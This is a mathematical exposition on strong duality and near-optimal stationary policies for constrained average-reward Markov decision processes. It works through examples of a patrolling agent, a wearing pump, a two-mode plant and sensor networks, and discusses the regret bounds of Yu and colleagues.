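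In the patrol example, one corner is "stay in R2". If staying in R2 earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0, the best policy for an agent starting in R1 is to go through R0 to R2 and stay there. The division formula alone would not produce this policy, because it does not specify what to do in R0 and R1, to which the corner assigns no time.

*Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026), which applies constrained models to sensor networks, describes the corners more directly. It takes from earlier literature the result that each corner belongs to a deterministic policy that spends all its time in one recurrent class. If the policy divided its time between two classes, the point would be a weighted average of their occupation measures and so not a corner. Outside the class, the policy only has to bring the agent into it, and Kallenberg's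 search for actions that may lead into a given set of states finds the actions that do this.

### From the polytope to duality

Let $q^*$ now be an optimal solution of the linear programme that maximises $r^\top q$ over the whole polytope $\mathcal P$ subject to $g^\top q\ge b$. Stationary policies that satisfy the constraint can't earn more than $r^\top q^*$, since everything they achieve lies in $\mathcal P$. To show that they can come arbitrarily close to this value, the proof considers two cases.

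Suppose that some interior point $\bar q$ has slack, so $g^\top\bar q>b$. Move from the optimum slightly towards it:

$$q_\theta=(1-\theta)\,q^*+\theta\,\bar q,\qquad 0<\theta<1.$$

This point has positive entries wherever $\bar q$ has them, so it is interior and some stationary policy achieves it. It meets the constraint with slack at least $\theta\,(g^\top\bar q-b)$. Its reward is below the optimum by $\theta\,(r^\top q^*-r^\top\bar q)$, which is at most $\theta$ because rewards lie between 0 and 1. As $\theta$ tends to zero, the reward tends to $r^\top q^*$.

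For example, let the patrolling agent start in R1, earn 1 for each step in R2 and have to spend at least half its time in R1. The best point in the tetrahedron is $x_1=x_2=1/2$, which no stationary policy achieves from R1. Take $\bar q$ with $x_1=0.6$, $x_2=0.2$ and $y_1=y_2=0.05$, which puts the agent in R1 for 65 per cent of the time. With $\theta=0.04$ the mixture is

$$x_1=0.504,\qquad x_2=0.488,\qquad y_1=y_2=0.002.$$

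The corresponding policy leaves R1 and R2 with a probability of about 0.004 per step and chooses between two options with equal probability in R0. It spends 50.6 per cent of its time in R1 and earns an average of 0.49 per step, compared with an upper bound of 0.5.

Suppose instead that no interior point has slack. Interior points come arbitrarily close to every point of $\mathcal P$, so $g^\top q\le b$ on all of $\mathcal P$. The points that meet the constraint therefore meet it with equality and maximize $g^\top q$ over $\mathcal P$, so they form a face of the polytope (a corner, an edge, a flat side or the whole of $\mathcal P$). A linear function on a face has its maximum at one of the face's corners, which is also a corner of $\mathcal P$. A deterministic policy achieves that corner, so the optimum is attained.

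This last argument works only with a single constraint. With two constraints, the points that satisfy both may be only part of a face, and the best of them need not be a corner of $\mathcal P$.

The pump that wears out shows how strong duality can hold without the Slater condition. Let the operator tolerate no leaks in the long run, so $b=1$. No policy can do better than that, so none meets the constraint with a margin. The best policy within the limit overhauls the pump at wear 499 and earns 0.998 per step. Overhauling at 500 instead earns $500/501$ at an average cost of $1/501$, and always running earns 1 at a cost of 1. All other deterministic policies do worse than one of these three, so

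$$D(\lambda)=\max\Big(0.998,\ \ \frac{500-\lambda}{501},\ \ 1-\lambda\Big).$$

The three terms are equal at $\lambda=0.002$, and $D$ stays at 0.998 for all larger $\lambda$. There is no duality gap, and every $\lambda\ge 0.002$ is optimal. The same happens whenever no point of $\mathcal P$ has slack, because raising $\lambda$ then never raises the Lagrangian.

The rest of the proof is short. The polytope has flat sides, so the duality theorem of linear programming applies to it and also supplies a minimising $\lambda^*$. For any fixed $\lambda$, the function $r^\top q+\lambda(g^\top q-b)$ has its maximum over $\mathcal P$ at a corner. Stationary policies achieve all the corners, so this maximum is $D(\lambda)$. Together,

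$$J_r^*\;=\;\max_{q\in\mathcal P,\ g^\top q\ge b}r^\top q\;=\;\min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \max_{q\in\mathcal P}\big[r^\top q+\lambda(g^\top q-b)\big]\;=\;\min_{\lambda\ge0}D(\lambda).$$

The interior points are what makes the left-hand equality work when there is slack, and the corners are what makes the right-hand one work.

Since the programme in the middle doesn't involve the start state, the constrained optimum and the optimal Lagrange multipliers are the same from every start. For example, the patrolling agent's optimum is 1/2 from both R0 and R1, although a stationary policy attains it only from R0. The assumption that some stationary policy meets the constraint is also easy to check with a linear programming solver, because it holds whenever the programme is feasible. If any point of $\mathcal P$ meets the constraint, then either an interior point satisfies it strictly or a corner satisfies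 it with equality, and a stationary policy achieves that point.

Yu and colleagues leave it unclear whether the theorem extends to multichain models, because their lemma may fail there. It does not extend to multichain models in general, since the one-way plant has a duality gap of 1/2. From a clean start, stationary policies achieve both corners of the plant's polytope, so $D$ agrees with the linear programme. The proof fails at the step that moves from the optimum towards an interior point, because no stationary policy achieves the points this step reaches.

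### A bound on the price

Once strong duality holds, every policy gives some information about the optimal price. The value $D(\lambda^*)$ is at least the Lagrangian of any stationary policy $\pi$, so

$$J_r^*\;=\;D(\lambda^*)\;\ge\;J_r^{\pi}(s_1)+\lambda^*\big(J_g^{\pi}(s_1)-b\big).$$

For a policy $\bar\pi$ with a Slater margin of $\gamma$, this gives

$$\lambda^*\;\le\;\frac{J_r^*-J_r^{\bar\pi}(s_1)}{\gamma}\;\le\;\frac1\gamma.$$

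The bound $1/\gamma$ is familiar, but it previously required assuming strong duality. The theorem makes this assumption unnecessary for weakly communicating models.

The bound $1/\gamma$ on the optimal Lagrange multiplier can be very loose. The machine that may be broken at most 20 per cent of the time is broken 1/11 of the time if it is always run gently. The margin is $1/5-1/11\approx0.109$, so the bound is about 9.2, while the optimal multiplier is 0.5. The bound is looser still for the pump with a budget of 0.05. Overhauling at 499 has a margin of 0.05, which gives a bound of 20, but the optimal multiplier is 0.002.

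Nearly all of this looseness comes from replacing the difference in gain by 1. For the machine, the constrained optimum is 0.6 and gentle running earns $6/11$, so the sharper fraction is

$$\frac{0.6-6/11}{0.109\ldots}=0.5,$$

which is exactly the true price. An operator who doesn't know the constrained optimum can put the unconstrained one, 2/3, in its place and still gets a bound of about 1.1. Policies that break the limit give bounds from below in the same way. Always running hard earns $1/15$ more than the constrained optimum and falls short of the threshold by $2/15$, so the price is at least 0.5.

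A learner needs such a bound because it has to know how high it may let the multiplier rise. Yu and colleagues cap it at $2/\gamma$, twice the proven bound, and the factor of two matters. Their algorithm keeps

$$\text{Regret}(T)+\lambda\,\text{Violation}(T)\ \le\ \Delta$$

for every $\lambda$ between 0 and the cap, where $\Delta$ grows like $T^{2/3}$. Setting $\lambda=0$ bounds the regret. It does not yet follow that the violation is small, because a learner that breaks the limit may have a very negative regret, which would make room for a large violation.

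Strong duality limits how negative the regret can be. For the combined reward $r+\lambda^*(g-b)$, the best gain is $D(\lambda^*)=J_r^*$, and the dynamic programming inequality holds for every state and action with some bias function $v$:

$$J_r^*+v(s)\ \ge\ r(s,a)+\lambda^*\big(g(s,a)-b\big)+\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,v(s').$$

Adding this up along the $T$ steps that the agent actually takes gives

$$\text{Regret}(T)\ \ge\ -\lambda^*\,\text{Violation}(T)-E,$$

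where $E$ collects the random fluctuations of $v$ and, with high probability, is at most of the order of the span of $v$ times $\sqrt T$. Each unit of violation therefore buys at most $\lambda^*$ units of reward, apart from this error. The operator who always ran the machine hard gained 1,000 units of reward at the cost of 2,000 units of violation, which is exactly the rate of 0.5.

Now put $\lambda=2/\gamma$ in the upper bound and combine it with the lower one. If the violation is positive, then

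$$\Big(\frac2\gamma-\lambda^*\Big)\text{Violation}(T)\le\Delta+E,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{Violation}(T)\le\gamma\,(\Delta+E),$$

because $\lambda^*\le1/\gamma$. With a cap of only $1/\gamma$, the bracket could be zero and the argument would give nothing.

If there were a duality gap, with $D(\lambda^*)$ exceeding $J_r^*$ by some $\delta$, the same calculation would add $-\delta T$ to the lower bound on the regret, and the bound on the violation would grow in proportion to $T$. In the one-way plant, a manager who converts on the first day has a regret of about $-T$ and a violation of about $T/2$. Since $\lambda^* = 1$, the violation accounts for only half of the extra reward, and the duality gap of 1/2 per day accounts for the other half.

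With this argument, Yu and colleagues obtain regret and constraint violation of order $T^{2/3}$ for models with linear features, improving on the $T^{3/4}$ of Ghosh and colleagues. The algorithm needs $\gamma$ as an input, but it does not need to know the policy that has this margin. Its analysis also assumes that an optimal stationary policy with constant gains exists, which strong duality does not guarantee.

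### How much of the theorem was new

Yu and colleagues describe their theorem as, to the best of their knowledge, the first strong duality result for weakly communicating models over stationary policies. Most of the novelty lies in the restriction to stationary policies, because strong duality over history-dependent policies was available much earlier. Hordijk and Kallenberg's linear programme of 1984 gives the best value over general policies in any finite model, and its dual gives the Lagrange multipliers. For weakly communicating models, Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved in 2005 that general policies achieve every point of $\mathcal P$ from every initial state. Strong duality over general policies then follows from the duality theorem of linear programming.

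Yu and colleagues acknowledge this route and explain why they didn't take it. Their regret analysis compares the learner with a policy whose total reward over $H$ steps differs from $H$ times its gain by at most one span. Stationary policies have this property, but a policy that depends on the whole history may not. They therefore had to show that stationary policies reach the same optimal value as general ones, at least in the limit, and that duality holds for stationary policies.

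The main geometric facts behind this had also been published, without proof, in the one-sentence remark by Mannor and Tsitsiklis. Yu and colleagues credit the remark in a footnote and supply the proof, which relies on policies with a single recurrent class. Such policies had also appeared in *Fast convergence to state-action frequency polytopes for Markov Decision Processes*.

The closest result, Ross and Varadarajan's 1989 theorem on nearly optimal stationary policies under a sample-path constraint, is older than any of these. Strong duality for communicating models follows from it with little extra work. A stationary policy that meets the constraint in every run also meets it in expectation. The best value under the sample-path constraint equals that of the linear programme over $\mathcal P$, because the schedules of Mannor and Tsitsiklis reach every point of $\mathcal P$ in each run and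 no policy can stay outside $\mathcal P$ for long. So stationary policies come arbitrarily close to this value, which equals the minimum of the dual function. The same holds for weakly communicating models, which differ from communicating ones only by states that the process leaves for good under every policy, and these do not affect long-run averages.

The 2026 preprint doesn't cite Ross and Varadarajan, Hordijk and Kallenberg, or *Achieving Target State-Action Frequencies in Multichain Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, which noted in 2002 that stationary policies cannot in general reach a given target. Its claim to be first is fair if it refers to an explicit theorem with a complete proof, but the theorem could easily have been derived from results from 1989 and 2005. Nobody seems to have written it down, perhaps because the people who proved those results were interested in policies,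 and the people who needed duality for their algorithms read a different literature. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, for instance, used the theorem for discounted rewards instead in their patrol example.

Other authors avoid the question by choosing a larger class of policies. Wei and colleagues, whose sample bounds also cover weakly communicating models, compare their learner, which also outputs a mixture of deterministic policies, with other such mixtures. The occupation measures of these mixtures form a polytope by construction, so duality follows immediately. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* also attains its optimum with a mixture. At the first step, the agent draws one of several recurrent classes at random, travels there and follows a fixed policy forever. This works in a communicating model because the agent can reach every class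 from every start, and the journey doesn't affect the long-run average.

Such a mixture attains the optimum exactly, which stationary policies sometimes can't. But it may meet the limits only on average over the draw, like the coin toss on the plant's first day. If an interior point of $\mathcal P$ satisfies the limits, a policy built from it meets them in every run. For a safety budget, this is often worth a small loss of reward.

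### Infinitely many states

The proof depends in several places on the model having finitely many states and actions. A polytope has finitely many corners, a linear function attains its maximum at one of them, and the duality theorem of linear programming needs no further conditions. For this reason, Yu and colleagues leave models with infinitely many states or actions as an open problem.

One difficulty with infinitely many states is that the long-run fractions of time spent in them may not add up to one. If the pump's wear had no upper limit, an operator who always ran it would pass through each level of wear exactly once. The long-run fraction of time at every level would be zero, so this policy would have no occupation measure in $\mathcal P$, although its gain would be 1. Theories of infinite models exclude such behaviour with an additional condition, commonly tightness, which requires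 that for every $\varepsilon>0$ a single bounded set of states accounts for at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the time under every measure considered.

Infinite state spaces also arise in problems that look finite. In *Constrained Average-Reward Intermittently Observable MDPs*, Avrachenkov, Dhiman and Kavitha (2025) study a finite model whose controller, at each step, observes the state completely with probability $\rho$ and otherwise learns nothing. The controller has to act on its belief, the probability distribution of the current state given what it knows. This belief depends only on the last observed state and the actions since then. The set of possible action sequences is countably infinite, so the set of beliefs is countable.

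An earlier duality theory for infinite models requires a certain set of measures to be tight. Avrachenkov and colleagues point out that they can't use this theory, because with bounded costs the set is too large to be tight. They instead assume that the underlying finite model is recurrent. They then show that under every stationary policy the beliefs have one recurrent class, which the process reaches in finite expected time.

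The proof also uses a Lyapunov function, which is a function on the beliefs that falls by at least a fixed amount per step on average outside a finite set of beliefs, whatever the controller does. Let $\mu$ be 1 for the beliefs in which the controller is certain of the state, and $1+1/\rho$ for all others. From an uncertain belief, the next observation comes with probability $\rho$ and lowers $\mu$ by $1/\rho$, so the average fall is at least 1 per step. This keeps the process from drifting into ever longer sequences of unobserved steps. Two theorems from Altman's book then give strong duality and an optimal stationary policy, both with and without a constraint.

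Their example is a wireless channel whose state the controller can't influence. A belief then reduces to the last observed state $s$ and its age $\eta$, the number of steps since the observation. The long-run fraction of time in each belief is

$$\nu(s,\eta)=\kappa(s)\,\rho\,(1-\rho)^{\eta},$$

where $\kappa$ is the stationary distribution of the channel. For $\rho=1/2$, ages of 10 or more take up about 0.1 per cent of the time. One can therefore cut the infinite programme off at a moderate age and solve the rest on a computer with little error.

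This result extends the unichain theorem to a particular infinite model. It doesn't address the difficulty that weak communication adds, because the beliefs have a single recurrent class under every policy.

Haskell and Jain (2018), in *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes*, allow much more general state and action spaces, which may be continuous, and impose infinitely many constraints. The long-run distribution of a second reward must be at least as good as a benchmark distribution for every decision-maker who prefers more to less and dislikes risk. This amounts to limiting the average shortfall below $\eta$ for each $\eta$ in an interval, and each of these constraints is linear in the occupation measure. The dual problem then contains an increasing concave function of the reward in place of a single number $\lambda$. Haskell and Jain keep $\eta$ in a bounded interval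 because allowing all real values would cause major technical difficulties.

In their formulation, though, the optimiser chooses the start distribution along with the policy. A stationary policy can then begin in its own stationary distribution, even one spread over several recurrent classes. In the two-way plant, the policy would never convert in either state, and the plant would start clean or dirty with probability 1/2 each. This attains the optimum of 1/2, but only because the start state is not fixed. A version of the 2026 theorem for infinite spaces would have to hold from a given start state, and it would need a substitute for the interior points that let a stationary policy move between classes.

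## What optimal and near-optimal policies look like in weakly communicating models

Strong duality gives the value of the constrained problem, but an operator also needs a policy. In a weakly communicating model, the linear programme may have an optimum that no stationary policy produces. Splitting the optimum into deterministic policies helps show when this happens.

### Two deterministic policies for one limit

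A limit $g^\top q\ge b$ cuts the flow polytope $\mathcal P$ along a plane. What remains is again a polytope, and the linear programme has an optimum at one of its corners. That corner is either a corner of $\mathcal P$ or a new one, where the plane crosses an edge of $\mathcal P$. An edge joins two corners, so the optimum mixes at most two of them:

$$q^*=w\,q_1+(1-w)\,q_2,\qquad 0\le w\le1.$$

Each corner belongs to a deterministic policy that spends all its time in one recurrent class.

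With $m$ limits, the optimum lies on a face of $\mathcal P$ with at most $m$ dimensions. By Carathéodory's theorem, every point of such a face is a mixture of at most $m+1$ of its corners. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* lowers this count for a network whose sensors share one channel. Each sensor has a transmission budget and the network has a total budget, so a network with two sensors has three limits. The total is the sum of the sensors' transmissions, so only two of these limits are independent, and three deterministic policies are enough instead of four. The proof sketch loosely describes the set achieved by stationary policies as a polytope, but the count is still right because it depends only on the corners of $\mathcal P$.

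The search for the best multipliers produces the deterministic policies used in the mixture, because a solver finds one at each trial value. The sensor paper proposes to record each policy's averages and choose the weights at the end with a small linear programme. It records the averages separately for each recurrent class, since a scheduler that never updates some source leaves the receiver's estimate of that source frozen, and the averages then depend on the frozen value. In an example with three sources and two sensors, the dual value was within 3.7 per cent of the optimum after 40 rounds and within 0.05 per cent after 200.

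### When one stationary policy can produce the mixture

Suppose the recurrent classes of the two deterministic policies share a state. Dividing each entry of $q^*$ by its state's total then gives a policy that uses the actions of both. Under this policy, the agent can move between the two classes through the shared state, so they merge into one recurrent class. In the remaining states, the agent takes actions that lead towards this class. The stationary distribution is then unique, and the policy produces $q^*$ from every starting state.

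For example, let the agent that patrols

↻ R1 ⇄ R0 ⇄ R2 ↻

earn 1 for each step in R0 and have to spend at least 60 per cent of its time in R1. The best mixture gives weight 0.2 to "stay in R1" and 0.8 to "shuttle between R0 and R1". Both policies visit R1, so one stationary policy is enough: stay in R1 with probability 1/3, otherwise go to R0 and come straight back. The agent spends 60 per cent of its time in R1 and earns 0.4 per step. If it starts in R2, it first walks to R1.

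If the classes have no state in common, the division formula gives a policy that never leaves whichever class it enters first. No other stationary policy can match $q^*$ better, because its action probabilities must equal the ratios in $q^*$ wherever it spends a positive share of its time. So no stationary policy can achieve the mixture from a start inside one of the classes. Starting outside both classes helps only if the agent can make the probability of entering the first class before the second exactly $w$. The patrolling agent can do this from R0. A plant that always opens in clean mode can't, even though its construction phase lies outside both classes. Even when the agent can do this, each run stays in one class forever, so the policy meets the limit only on average over runs.

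Counting shows how separate classes and random choices compete. In the unichain count, the balance equations of the $k$ visited states add up to $0=0$, which leaves $k-1$ independent ones. If the visited states form $c$ separate classes, the equations of each class add up to $0=0$ on their own, and only $k-c$ are independent. The rest of the count is unchanged, so at a corner solution

$$(\text{extra actions})+(\text{separate classes})\ \le\ m+1,$$

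where an extra action is any action beyond the first in a state. With one limit, a corner solution has either one class and at most one coin, or two classes and no coin at all. The plant that can convert in both directions is of the second kind. Its optimum consists of running clean half the time and dirty half the time, and the solution contains no instruction for getting from one to the other.

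An operator should check whether the programme has other optimal solutions before giving up on a stationary policy. In the patrol problem of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues, the agent earns 1 in R0 and must spend at least a third of its time in each of R1 and R2. One optimal corner solution spends a third of the time staying in R1 and two thirds shuttling between R0 and R2. These two classes are separate, so no stationary policy produces this solution. The other optimal corner is its mirror image, and no stationary policy produces it either. But every point strictly between the two corners is also optimal and has positive entries everywhere, so a stationary policy produces it. The midpoint gives the rule of choosing each available move with probability 1/2. The simplex method returns a corner solution and so misses this rule, but an interior-point method can find it. In unichain models the simplex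 method has the advantage, because it keeps the number of randomisations low.

### Rare switching

When the optimal mixture is unique and its classes are separate, a stationary policy can only approach it, by switching between the classes rarely. Let the manager of the two-way plant, which must run clean at least half the time, convert a clean plant with probability $\varepsilon$ each day. If he used the same probability for a dirty plant, the plant would run clean on a fraction $(1-\varepsilon)/2$ of days, slightly too few, because conversion days count for neither mode. Yu and colleagues therefore make the dirty stays a little shorter, with a conversion probability of $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$. The plant then runs clean on exactly half of all days in the long run, and its gain is

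$$J_r=\frac12-\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

The span of the bias follows from the equation for a clean plant. It earns nothing today, and with probability $\varepsilon$ it is dirty tomorrow, so

$$J_r+v_r(\text{clean})=(1-\varepsilon)\,v_r(\text{clean})+\varepsilon\,v_r(\text{dirty}),$$

$$v_r(\text{dirty})-v_r(\text{clean})=\frac{J_r}{\varepsilon}=\frac1{2\varepsilon}-\frac1{1-\varepsilon}.$$

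| Conversion probability, clean plant | Average stay, clean and dirty | Gain | Span of the reward bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 and 8 days | 0.389 | 3.9 |
| 0.01 | 100 and 98 days | 0.490 | 49.0 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 and 998 days | 0.499 | 499.0 |

The manager loses about $\varepsilon$ per day, and the span is about $1/(2\varepsilon)$, so each halving of the loss doubles the span.

The bias of $g$ behaves the same way with the opposite sign. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, a clean start is worth exactly 49 more clean days than a dirty one. At the optimal multiplier $\lambda^*=1$, the two biases nearly cancel, and the bias of the combined reward $r+\lambda^*g$ has a span of about 0.01. The long stays are therefore not visible from the combined bias at $\lambda^*$, but they are visible at other multipliers, where the span is about 49 for $\lambda=0$ and 147 for $\lambda=4$.

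### Why regret bounds assume an optimal stationary policy

A learner can't avoid those other prices, because it has to search for the right one. The algorithm of Yu and colleagues lets $\lambda$ range from 0 to $2/\gamma$ and limits its value estimates to a spread of $2\zeta$, where

$$\zeta=\text{sp}(v_r^*)+\frac2\gamma\,\text{sp}(v_g^*)$$

and the starred biases belong to an optimal stationary policy. The regret bound grows in proportion to $\zeta$. In the two-way plant no optimal stationary policy exists, so $\zeta$ is undefined, and along a sequence of ever better stationary policies it tends to infinity. The bound then gives no information, even though strong duality holds. The same applies to the bounds of Chen and colleagues, which contain the same spans. This is why a regret bound that scales with the span of an optimal policy has to assume that such a policy exists.

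Substituting a near-optimal policy is possible but has serious drawbacks. For the rule with $\varepsilon=0.01$, "Always clean" has a margin of $\gamma=1/2$, so $\zeta$ is about $49+4\times49=245$, and the algorithm limits the spread to 490. Over a million steps it uses episodes of 100 steps, in which the combined reward can't exceed 500 anyway, so the limit excludes almost nothing. The learner would lose another 10,000 units because its benchmark earns 0.49 per step instead of 0.5.

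One can retune the algorithm for this situation by taking $\varepsilon$ of order $T^{-1/4}$ and episodes of order $\sqrt T$. In the plant, a rough calculation then gives order $T^{3/4}$ for every term of the bound, including the reward lost in the benchmark itself. This is the rate of Ghosh and colleagues, so the 2026 improvement to $T^{2/3}$ would disappear without the assumption, at least by this argument.

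The difficulty comes from using a stationary policy as the benchmark in the proof, not from running the plant well. A manager who knows the transitions can use the nonstationary schedule of Mannor and Tsitsiklis, whose blocks of clean and dirty days get one day longer each time. After a million days he is between about 350 and 1,060 units behind the optimum in reward, and equally far behind in clean days, depending on where in a cycle he stops. Both shortfalls grow only like $\sqrt T$.

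### Growing phases, and what they have to remember

Growing phases attain the gain of 1/2 exactly on every run, but the manager has to keep track of a block length that increases forever. Finite memory is not enough. With finite memory, the state of the plant and the state of the memory together form a finite Markov chain, and every run ends in one of its recurrent classes. If conversions occur in that class, they take up a positive share of all days. If they don't, the plant stays in one mode forever. In both cases, the plant fails to spend half of all days clean and half dirty.

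Brázdil, Brožek and colleagues (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Long-run Average Objectives*, treat this trade-off in general. They look for a policy under which, with at least a given probability, several long-run averages all meet their targets on a single run. Such a policy may need infinite memory, but for any $\varepsilon>0$ a stationary randomised policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the targets. If the targets apply only to expected averages, finite memory is enough to meet them exactly. Without a connection assumption, however, meeting targets for expected averages can require memory even approximately, as in the one-way plant. An earlier paper had claimed the opposite, and Brázdil and colleagues found the flaw.

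Some applications need both kinds of target at once, such as a good average over all customers and a decent chance of a good outcome for each one. *Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (2015) shows that near-optimal policies for this combined problem can need memory and randomness even with a single reward function, but that finite memory is enough to get within any $\varepsilon > 0$ of the optimum.

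A manager who accepts a small loss can also use phases of fixed length. Suppose he runs the plant clean for $n$ days, converts it, runs it dirty for $n-2$ days and converts it back. Each cycle lasts $2n$ days, half of them clean, and the gain is $1/2-1/n$. For $n=100$ this is 0.49, almost the same as the gain from rare switching with $\varepsilon=0.01$. He only has to remember the day of the cycle.

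| Policy for the two-way plant | Memory | Gain | Clean share of a single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare switching, $\varepsilon=0.01$ | None | 0.4899 | 1/2 in the long run |
| Fixed phases, 100 clean and 98 dirty days | Day of the cycle | 0.49 | 1/2 of every 200 days |
| Growing phases | A count that grows for ever | 0.5 | 1/2 in the long run |
| One coin toss on the first day | The result of the toss | 0.5 in expectation | All or nothing |

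The coin toss suits a large fleet of plants better than a single plant. Brázdil and colleagues describe a file server that gives 20 per cent of its users 2,000 kilobytes per second and the others 20. The expected speed is 416 kilobytes per second. This is a fair measure for the server's owner, but no user gets that speed.

### Safety over short periods

All of these policies satisfy the limit on the long-run average, except that the coin toss can violate it in individual runs. But people who live near the plant experience it over months and years. With rare switching at $\varepsilon=0.01$, a plant that is dirty on the first of the month stays dirty for all 30 days with probability $(97/98)^{30}\approx0.74$. Since the plant is in dirty mode about half the time, roughly 36 per cent of months have no clean days.

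The share of days that the plant spends in clean mode varies less over longer periods, but the variation shrinks slowly. Its standard deviation is about 24 percentage points over a year, and it takes about 245,000 days, or 670 years, to fall to one point. A smaller $\varepsilon$ makes the stays longer, so the necessary period grows like $1/\varepsilon$. Reducing $\varepsilon$ therefore improves the stationary policy's gain but makes the policy worse for anybody with a short horizon.

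Phases that keep growing are eventually even worse. By the millionth day, each phase lasts about 1,400 days, so the plant runs dirty for nearly four years at a time, although the long-run average still tends to 1/2.

If the phases have fixed lengths, the manager can choose the period. For example, if every 30 days must include 15 clean ones, he can run the plant clean for 15 days and dirty for 13, and use the other two days for the two conversions. This earns $13/30\approx0.433$ per day, about 0.067 less than the long-run optimum. A regulator who cares about monthly levels should set a monthly limit, because the long-run problem doesn't penalise a long dirty stretch if an equally long clean one follows.

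### A second limit

Strong duality over stationary policies can fail when a second limit is added. It fails in the earlier example of the two-way plant, where the second limit requires that conversions take up no time in the long run. If the plant starts clean, stationary policies that meet both limits earn 0, while the dual value is 1/2.

The dual function now has a price $\lambda_1$ for the limit on clean running and a price $\lambda_2$ for the limit on conversions. The three corners of the polytope, "always clean", "always dirty" and "convert every day", give

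$$D(\lambda_1,\lambda_2)=\max\Big(\frac{\lambda_1}2,\ \ 1-\frac{\lambda_1}2,\ \ -\frac{\lambda_1}2-\lambda_2\Big)=\max\Big(\frac{\lambda_1}2,\ 1-\frac{\lambda_1}2\Big).$$

The dual function does not depend on the second multiplier, which applies to conversions. "Always clean" and "always dirty" together determine the dual function, and both meet the second constraint with equality, so the multiplier does not affect their Lagrangian values. The agent would have to convert to combine the two policies, but the dual function does not account for this.

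The gap closes as soon as the second limit leaves any room for conversions, which suggests the right condition. Let a weakly communicating model have $m$ limits $g_i^\top q\ge b_i$, and suppose some policy meets all of them with slack. Its occupation measure lies in $\mathcal P$. If we move from there a short way towards an interior point of $\mathcal P$, we reach an interior point $\bar q$ that still has slack in every limit. The rest of the proof for one limit then carries over. Let $q^*$ be the optimum of the linear programme with all $m$ limits. Mixing a small share of $\bar q$ into $q^*$ gives an interior point, which some stationary policy produces. It meets every limit, because both $q^*$ and $\bar q$ do, and its reward tends to the optimum as the share tends to 0. The dual side doesn't change, so

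$$\sup_{\pi}J_r^\pi(s_1)=\max_{q\in\mathcal P,\ g_i^\top q\ge b_i}r^\top q=\min_{\lambda\ge0}D(\lambda),$$

where the supremum is over stationary policies that meet all $m$ limits. If the policy with slack has a margin of at least $\gamma$ in each limit, the optimal prices add up to at most $1/\gamma$, by the same calculation as for one price.

The proof uses slack only to find an interior point within the limits, and such a point may exist without slack. Suppose the plant must run clean on exactly half of all days. This is equivalent to two limits, at least half and at most half, and no policy can satisfy both with slack. But the rare-switching rules satisfy the requirement exactly and correspond to interior points, so the duality gap is zero.

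One more linear programme checks the condition. It maximises a number $t$ subject to the balance equations, all the limits, and $q(s,a)\ge t$ for every action in every state of $C$, the set of states that can recur. If the largest $t$ is positive, an interior point meets the limits and strong duality holds. For the plant whose conversions may take no time, the largest $t$ is 0.

A result of 0 means that the limits rule out some actions in the long run, but it doesn't prove that there is a gap. One can then delete every action that gets zero time in every solution within the limits. If the remaining actions still connect the remaining states into a single class, the same proof works inside that class, since the agent can reach it from any start. In the plant, this deletes the conversions, and the remaining actions no longer connect the clean and dirty states.

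The sensor network passes the test because all its budgets are positive, so a scheduler that activates each sensor rarely and at random stays strictly below every budget. In the two-sensor example, the budgets are 0.35 and 0.30 of all time slots for the individual sensors and 0.5 for the total. Activating each sensor with probability 0.15 leaves a margin of at least 0.15 in all three. Mixing a little of this scheduler's occupation measure into the optimum gives a stationary policy that has only a slightly higher cost and stays within every budget on every run. A battery-powered sensor needs that guarantee because the initial random draw could otherwise leave it permanently over budget.
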